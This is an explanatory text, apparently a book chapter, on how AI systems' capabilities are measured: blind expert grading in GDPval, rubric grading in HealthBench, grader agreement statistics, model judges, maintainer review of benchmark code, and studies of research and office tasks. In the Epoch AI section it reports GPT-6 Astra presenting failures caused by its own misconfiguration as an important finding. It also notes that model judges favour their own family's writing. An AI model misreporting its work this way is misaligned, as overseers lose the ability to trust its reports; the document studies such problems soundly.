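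### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Transfer should be easier if a system has learned the principle behind its answers, as the children who understood refraction had. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test for this. The test relies on the fact that a few examples usually fit many rules. If 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, the rule could be doubling, which turns 3 into 6, or powers of two, which turns 3 into 8. The rules a learner tends to infer are its inductive bias, and they give a clue to how it already understands the subject.

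Vafa and colleagues repeatedly train a model on small sets of new examples and see how it generalizes from them. In their best-known experiment, the model had learned to predict the paths of planets around stars. Newton's law explains these paths by a force between planet and star, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had discovered this law should need only a few examples to learn to predict the forces.

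The model predicted the orbits very well. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict forces, and looked for the equation that best described its predictions. They got complicated formulas with no physical meaning instead of Newton's law, and the formulas were different for different samples of solar systems. The model seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but were little use for anything else.

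An examiner who tested only the orbits would have missed this, because predicting them doesn't require the law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and astronomers could use his rules to predict a planet's position. But these rules alone don't give the force between two bodies of any mass at any distance, so someone who knew only them would struggle with the new task.

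The result is weaker evidence about what models can't learn. This model was trained only on orbits, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding a law that covers other situations. A scientist looks for such a law partly because she also knows about falling apples and tides. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra understands gravity, since Newton's law appears many times in that model's training data and the model has solved unpublished physics problems that required adapting known formulas. But the experiment does show that a model can predict accurately, even on new examples of the same kind, without having learned the principle.

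### Defining a concept and applying it

Language models have the opposite advantage, because their training text includes the principles. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether models could use concepts that they could define. It calls the failure to do so "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress the Russian empress Catherine the Great.

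An examiner can test a student's understanding of a concept with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, and those questions detect them. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every question correctly without understanding it. An exam can therefore be a valid test of understanding for people but not for machines.

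Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and asked seven models to define each one. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. Each model then had to recognise examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, produce its own examples, and edit text so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

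The models averaged 0.55 at recognising examples and 0.40 at producing and editing them, on a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means doing no better than chance. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions right, so 0.55 corresponds to about 72% correct answers.

People also define concepts they can't apply. Many students can recite the definition of statistical significance and then misread a result, which is why good exams include problems as well as definitions. Applying a concept is also harder than defining it. Finding a word that fits a rhyme, a metre and a meaning at once requires more than knowing what a rhyme is. The rhyme example is stronger evidence than the averages because GPT-4o could identify its own mistake, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when writing.

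All seven models are now old, so their failure rates are not a guide to current systems. Newer models still sometimes fail this way. In the 2026 physics test, two systems found the right paper and then used its formulas unchanged. But GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the test's problems, and few of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from answering a familiar version of the question instead. Leading models now seem to fail this way much less often, although neither test asked them to define a concept first.

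### What uneven performance shows

Poor performance in a distant field is evidence against an AI system's general capability, but hardly any evidence against its expertise in a field where it does well. Critics often cite a system's weak fields as evidence that it has no real expertise in its strong ones, but by that standard few people would be experts either. Nobody doubts a surgeon's skill because she plays chess badly, and one student who learned to recall long strings of digits had no such skill with letters.

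Uneven performance within a field is more serious. People learn most subjects in roughly the same order, so an employer can assume that someone who solves university-level mathematics problems can also do arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could solve very hard university-level problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic. When a system has gaps like these, success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on easier ones, so an examiner has to test both.

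Failure on a new task is more informative when the task depends on the same principle as one the system can already do. A system that predicts orbits but can't calculate forces has probably not learned mechanics. Failing to diagnose pneumonia would be weaker evidence of this, because the system may simply have learned no medicine. Success in one field is likewise the strongest evidence of ability in another when the two place similar demands on the system. A model that writes reliable programs will probably be good at logic puzzles, but its programs are little evidence of whether it can judge how a nervous witness will come across to a jury.

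## Grading by human experts

Most of what professionals produce, such as contracts, care plans and sales forecasts, has no answer key, and neither does a judgment about how a witness will come across to a jury. Two good lawyers may draft the same contract differently, and a program can't check either draft against a stored answer. To find out whether an AI system can do such work, examiners have to ask people who do it for a living.

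### What to ask the graders

In a blind comparison, a grader receives a task and two pieces of work, one by the system and one by a professional, and says which is better without knowing which is which. This suits an employer who wants to know whether the system works as well as the people who do the job now. Nobody has to define good work in advance, because the grader only has to prefer one piece to the other. For the same reason, a win doesn't show that the system's work was good. Both pieces may be unusable, and the system will win more often if the examiner hires weaker professionals.

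A written rubric lists what the work must contain and avoid, with points for each item. Suppose a rubric for replying to someone with chest pain gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for suggesting that it is probably indigestion. A reply that recommends an ambulance in plain language but adds that it is probably indigestion earns 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. A rubric suits an examiner who wants to know whether work meets a fixed standard and where it falls short. But it covers only what its writers thought of, so graders who follow it can miss an unusual mistake or an unusually good idea.

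In journal-style refereeing, specialists decide for themselves what matters in the work. They give reasons for their verdict, and an editor settles disagreements. This suits work that is supposed to be new, so First Proof used it for proofs that might take an unexpected route. It also demands the most of the graders, and two referees may apply different standards without realising it.

### GDPval

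OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known blind comparison of AI systems with professionals. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital.

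Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other people reviewed each task at least three times. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to handling reservations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

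Human experts graded the models' work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their choice. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure was 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. The models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. Graders most often rejected work by Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok because it didn't follow the instructions, and work by GPT-5 because it had formatting errors.

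A win rate does not show how bad the losses are, and many users would prefer a system that narrowly loses half its comparisons to one that loses a tenth of them disastrously. To see how bad GPT-5's losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons it had lost. These experts considered about 3% of its losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% unfit for use. They found nearly half acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

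The tasks also come with nearly all the information a worker needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can do a well-defined job, but weaker evidence that it can work out what the job is.

### Later results and their graders

GDPval scores have since risen steeply, but not all of them come from human graders. The most recent score that clearly does is in Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* (2026), where the best model won or tied against industry experts about 74% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports higher scores but does not state who graded the work. By July, the only version of GDPval in the results of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) was GDPval-AA, which the testing firm Artificial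 Analysis runs with AI models as graders.

| Published | Best result listed | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: 47.6% wins or ties | Human experts, blind |
| Early 2026 | Best model: about 74% wins or ties | Human experts, blind |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 84.9% wins or ties | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 1,760 Elo | Model judges |

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September gave no GDPval score, but the company still used the benchmark in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December report on how businesses use its models.

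GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the version introduced in June 2026 uses three model judges in rotation and sets the human experts' work at roughly 1,000. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 therefore implies that the judges would prefer its work to a professional's about

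1 / (1 + 10^(−494/400)) ≈ 0.94,

or 94% of the time. In OpenAI's April results, its wins and ties together came to 84.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference goes the other way. Its rating of 962 implies that it would win 45% of the time, while OpenAI credited it with 67.3%.

The scores may differ because the model judges favor different qualities than OpenAI's graders do. They could also differ because Artificial Analysis ran the models in its own harness and OpenAI's percentages count every tie as a success. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

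### How often graders agree

If experts disagree about which piece of work is better, a win rate partly depends on who graded the work. The usual measure of this is inter-rater agreement, or how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same work. In GDPval, human graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other chose a winner.

A rate of 71% is less impressive than it looks, because two people who guess will often agree by chance. With two equally popular options, they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this by dividing the actual improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement:

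κ = (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42.

A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. This calculation leaves out GDPval's ties. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable for their three-way verdicts.

Chance agreement also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked the professional's work 87.5% of the time without even looking would agree on

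0.875² + 0.125² ≈ 0.78,

or 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and they explain this by the fact that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's. That is plausible, but lopsided verdicts would raise agreement even if the graders were no better at telling good work from bad.

Agreement can also be used to estimate how often graders are right, if one piece of work really is better than the other and the graders make mistakes independently. Two equally reliable graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *p*, then

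p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives a *p* of about 0.82. Each grader is therefore wrong about 18% of the time. Now suppose a system's work is better than the professional's in 80% of comparisons. The graders will credit it with 82% of its true wins and, by mistake, with 18% of its true losses:

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69.

A true win rate of 80% thus appears as about 69%. Random mistakes pull every score towards 50%, making strong systems look weaker and weak ones look stronger. Claude Opus 4.1's score was so close to 50% that such mistakes would hardly have changed it.

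These assumptions are too simple for extreme scores. They imply that no system could score above 82%, even if its work were always better, yet GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. Counting ties as successes may explain part of this, and graders probably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly better.

Using more graders helps. If three graders judge each comparison and the majority decides, the verdict is right about 92% of the time, and the true 80% appears as 75%. But this works only if the graders make different mistakes. If attractive slides impress all three, they will agree and still be wrong, and agreement statistics won't reveal the error.

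### Research ideas before and after the experiment

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 specialists in language processing write research ideas and an AI system generate ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a single style, and 79 specialists then reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, the reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers saw only the written ideas, and experts can judge a piece of work differently once someone has acted on it.

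The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, because most of the writers came up with them on the spot. Si and colleagues also split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group placed near the top or bottom. The groups matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average over many reviewers can still reveal a difference between two sources of ideas, but one review is very weak evidence of an idea's quality.

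In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned the human and AI ideas to 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other specialists then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

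The reversal is less certain than the larger fall, because there were only 43 projects and some people carried out their ideas better than others. But the fall alone casts doubt on the first set of reviews. A reviewer of a proposal has to imagine how the experiment will turn out, so an idea that sounds original can score well even if it doesn't work. When experts grade a plan, whether for research, treatment or marketing, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and examiners should check their grades against results where they can.

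### Rubrics in medicine

Rubrics leave less room for general impressions, because the grader answers many narrow questions instead of a broad one. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. Every conversation has its own criteria, worth between −10 and 10 points each. The 48,562 criteria are far too many for physicians to check every time a new model comes out, so the researchers use GPT-4.1 to check which ones a reply meets.

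To test whether GPT-4.1 could be trusted to grade replies, Arora and colleagues had physicians decide whether replies met 34 widely used criteria. They then compared the model's verdicts, and each physician's, with those of other physicians. They measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that a reply met and criteria that it didn't, and equals 1 when the verdicts always match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 overall, and it scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes, which are groups of similar conversations, such as emergencies.

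The judge was therefore about as good as a physician at predicting what other physicians would decide. This is partly because physicians often disagreed with each other, even though each question was about one feature of one reply. A rubric shows what graders disagree about, which helps an examiner rewrite an unclear criterion, but it can't make them agree on what good care requires.

How many points to assign is also a matter of judgement. In the chest-pain example, deducting 4 points instead of 8 for mentioning indigestion would raise the reply's score from 30% to 50%. An examiner who cares most about dangerous mistakes can fail any reply that contains one, regardless of its score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a similar rule for a test of legal work, in which any material fabrication reduces the task's score to zero.

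### Style, length and clues to the source

Graders judge presentation as well as substance, often rightly, because a client has to be able to read the result. But good presentation can make up for poor content. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of its GDPval comparisons for plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets, 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, yet Claude came first overall.

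These figures don't prove that layout decided the comparisons, because tasks that call for slides differ in other ways from tasks that call for plain text. An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to view its files as images and check them before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt corrected some serious faults, such as the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs. But it can't have taught the model any more law or accounting, so the model's score on a test of professional knowledge should not have changed much.

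The simplest remedy is to mark substance and presentation separately. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, judges make one comparison for the quality of the analysis and another for the quality of the presentation. A buyer can then decide how much presentation matters.

Length causes a similar problem for rubrics. A reply that mentions every possible cause of a headache will meet more criteria than a short reply that picks out the likely ones, even if the short one is more useful to a worried patient. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI both adjust HealthBench scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 conversations, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an adjusted score of 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Any such adjustment depends on an assumption about how much an extra paragraph burdens the reader.

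Blind grading works only if graders can't tell who or what produced the work. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. A grader who recognises a machine's work may mark it down out of prejudice or up because of the machine's reputation, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

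Rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did, removes most of these clues. This works for a one-page research idea, but rewriting a slide deck or an advertisement would change what the graders are supposed to judge. A simpler safeguard is to ask graders, after they give their verdicts, which piece they think the machine produced. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. If their guesses are better than chance, the examiner can check whether graders who guessed right gave different verdicts from those who guessed wrong.

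### Mistakes that graders miss

GDPval graders spent an average of 109 minutes grading a task for the first time, while a professional needed nearly seven hours to do one. The graders could read the work carefully in that time, but they could not redo all of it. They might therefore miss a formula error deep in a spreadsheet, especially if the rest of the work looked professional.

An examiner can estimate how many errors the graders miss by planting some. Suppose the examiner plants 20 mistakes and the graders find 12 of them, or 60%. If they also find 30 of the system's own mistakes, the system probably made about 50 (30/0.6). The estimate depends on the planted mistakes being as hard to spot as the real ones. The real ones may be harder, because a system tends to make errors that it would rate as plausible, and readers may find them plausible too.

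Grading is hardest when the work is beyond the graders' own ability. In the physics test described earlier, experts at first rejected several correct answers from GPT-6 Astra. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a comparison has no upper limit, because an examiner can replace the professional's work with that of a stronger model. But graders must still be able to tell which piece is better, and they may unknowingly choose by style when both are better than anything they could produce.

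The best remedies give graders something easier to judge than the whole work. A mathematician who can't follow a proof can still check the statement that a proof-checking program has verified. An engineer can test a bridge design in a simulator, and a physician can compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy. When no such check exists, the examiner can at least test the graders on pairs where the better piece is already known, and give less weight to those who can't pick it out.

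### What expert grading costs

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review costs $86 on average at median US wages. At that rate, nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, would cost about $170,000. The real cost could be lower, because graders can rank several models' work together and get faster at tasks they have already seen. It could be higher, because experienced professionals charge more than the median.

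Users of AI systems have to pay for expert checking too. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals, whose average was 404 minutes. But if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and does the work from scratch in the 61% of cases where the result isn't good enough, the average task takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The gain then shrinks from a factor of 90 to 1.12. By the same method, GPT-4o would have slowed the professionals down. These figures are old, and a system that wins more often saves much more time, but review still takes time unless someone decides to trust the system without checking.

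### What model judges can and cannot replace

Models now do most grading of this kind because experts are expensive. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the earlier assumptions, in which an expert is right 82% of the time, the grader would be right about 75% of the time. It can grade thousands of comparisons overnight, and if its mistakes are random, grading more tasks can make up for its lower reliability.

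But a judge's mistakes may not be random. The automated grader agreed less with human experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. High average agreement does little to protect against such a bias. Suppose a system truly wins half its comparisons, and a judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time but always errs in the system's favour. The measured win rate will be 55%, and grading more tasks will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

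Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase by choosing the grader for each verdict at random from three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This should cancel much of each model's preference for its own family, but not a preference that all three share, such as one for the confident, well-organised prose that language models produce.

A study of peer review shows why human verdicts are still necessary. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's feedback on manuscripts to reports by paid experts. This alone could reflect only one language model's bias toward another's style. Former journal editors also favoured the AI feedback, which made the result more credible, but the study didn't examine whether the feedback helped the papers get published.

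OpenAI's automated grader couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public GDPval tasks because it had no internet access, could run programs only in Python and had trouble with sounds other than speech. The rubric judges in AA-Briefcase see the submitted work but not the sources it cites, and they are told to check only that citations are present, specific and well formed, so they could pass a convincing citation to a document that doesn't support the claim. First Proof's human referees caught a false citation of this kind because they knew the literature.

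Model judges are therefore most useful for applying criteria experts have already written, comparing many versions of a system during development, and finding obvious faults such as missing files. They are a poor substitute for experts in choosing the criteria, or in judging work that may contain an error the judge would also make. A judge that agreed with experts when grading last year's models may not agree with them on this year's, because as the work gets stronger, the differences between pieces get smaller and the mistakes get harder to find.

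An examiner can combine the two by having experts regrade a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge reports that a system won 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Experts regrade 100 of the wins and 100 of the losses, and they confirm 85 of the wins but turn 20 of the losses into wins. The corrected win rate is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.655,

or about 66% instead of 70%. This takes 200 expert verdicts instead of 1,000. The corrected figure is only as trustworthy as the experts who did the regrading, and with a sample of this size, it could easily be off by five points or so in either direction.

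## Whether test results predict performance in real work

Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know how it will perform on the job. No test measures this directly, so they need a test with high predictive validity, meaning that its results forecast job performance well. If a score reliably predicted how many bad clauses a system would miss in real contracts, a law firm could use the score without knowing whether the system was reasoning or relying on memory.

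A test can rank systems correctly and still mislead people about how good they are. Suppose three systems score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test, and do acceptable work on 20%, 30% and 40% of the tasks in a real job. Test scores correlate perfectly with job performance, so a buyer who picks the highest scorer gets the best of the three. But if the buyer expects it to fail on only 20% of the job's tasks, as it did on the test, they will be wrong, because it fails on 60%.

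### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programmers check code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, grades AI systems this way. In the projects themselves, a maintainer also has to approve a change before it goes into the shared code.

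METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would take an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers took per task.

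Finding no acceptable solutions in a sample of only four is compatible with a true rate of up to 49% by the Wilson method. METR (2026) then ran a larger study, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

Maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted in the past, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate to expect from a model, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before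 the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 solutions. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the correct figure for the model with an adjusted score of 50% might be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

Some of the rejected code had only quality problems, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. Other solutions broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Tests can miss such errors because they check only the cases their authors thought of.

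Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found valid solutions to only one problem. In this benchmark, the tests seem to pass bad code more often than they reject good code.

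Despite the rejections, the models may be able to write acceptable code, since each had only one attempt and human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. A user who reads all the code and sends it back for corrections loses only a few minutes to a rejection over style. But a test score that ignores style problems and hidden bugs is a poor guide for someone who wants to install the code unread.

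The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between test scores and adjusted scores may have been growing, because the adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. But this difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release.

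### Medical advice and the people who use it

A medical assistant for the public is only useful if patients describe their symptoms well and understand the advice. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, tested this with Rebecca Payne and other colleagues in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden, terrible headache, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

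The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

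The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. If anything, the control group was better at naming a relevant condition.

The models clearly had most of the knowledge needed to identify the conditions, since they used it when given the whole description. Much of that knowledge didn't reach participants in conversation, because they left out symptoms and often failed to pick out the right condition when a model suggested several. This is a failure to convey expertise, and a better interface or clearer answers might fix it.

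But some of the failures do reflect a lack of expertise. A good physician would have asked about the missing symptoms. Even with all the facts, the models often recommended the wrong level of care. In one case, two participants described a suspected brain haemorrhage in similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions were a poor guide to how well people would do when using the models. Conversations in which another model played the patient went better than the real ones, probably because a model describes symptoms more thoroughly. An examiner therefore has to test a system with members of the public to learn how it will work for them.

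All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also only imagined being ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or be more confused by fear.

### Designing experiments

Research requires judgement about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement with eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing good training data for a language model. In each task, the researcher must get the highest score they can with 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. The tasks have no fixed route to a solution, and the best possible score is far above what experts reach.

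The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This separates judgement from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same programming model and computing time. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

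The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes the figure. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

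Efficiency among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of the time taken, has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up, so the newer models are mainly getting to good results sooner. Which measure matters more depends on whether a laboratory is short of computing time or of ideas.

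Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Of those, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a published method in some important way. The models were worse than the experts at checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

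TasteVal makes research easier than usual because a program scores each attempt, typically within ten minutes. In real work, researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts, who could see their scores, might also have done worse without them.

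The test also supplies the research question, and choosing one may be harder for models than answering it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In a benchmark from Anthropic, models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect standard, as the two rounds of reviews of AI research ideas showed.

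### Real tasks at a research institute

Epoch AI tested this more directly by trying to automate its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

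One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been hard to catch from its final report alone. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An expert might also set the limit too low, but should be suspicious when a fifth of the runs produce no answer.

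In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees. A top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore doesn't show that a model could take over a job at Epoch AI, which compiles the index.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may not be far from useful. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

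| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The system improves greatly between the first two rows but still fails most tasks, while a much smaller improvement between the last two makes it fairly dependable. Test scores can therefore rise steadily for a long time with little practical benefit before the benefit suddenly increases. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, and the remaining ones at Epoch AI may be the hardest.

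The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it. If the test had included that task, the verdict would have been that AI could take over a small part of the work rather than none of it.

### The dispute over verifiable and open-ended tasks

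Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably, as a program can check a Lean proof of a long-open problem. One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Developers can get this signal from a code test within seconds, but may wait years to learn whether a research direction was good.

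METR's November tests support part of this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat skilled people. TasteVal's results also don't fit neatly into a division between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its tasks are open-ended because a researcher can try almost anything, and verifiable because a program scores the result. Models have improved on them very quickly, which suggests that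 the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable score, not the number of possible approaches.

There is good evidence that models do worse when success is hard to check, but much less evidence that this gap is growing. In METR's study of maintainers, the evidence for a growing gap was weak. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, the older Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 60% of its efficiency and the newer Opus 5.0 lost about 50%, so the newer model did not depend more on the scores.

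The answer also depends on how one measures the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates stays the same. Someone who uses the model for open-ended work can expect it to succeed twice as often as before.

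Measuring the best models is becoming harder even on verifiable tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Placing a 27-hour task on this scale requires timing people on it, and paying several experts for days of work is expensive.

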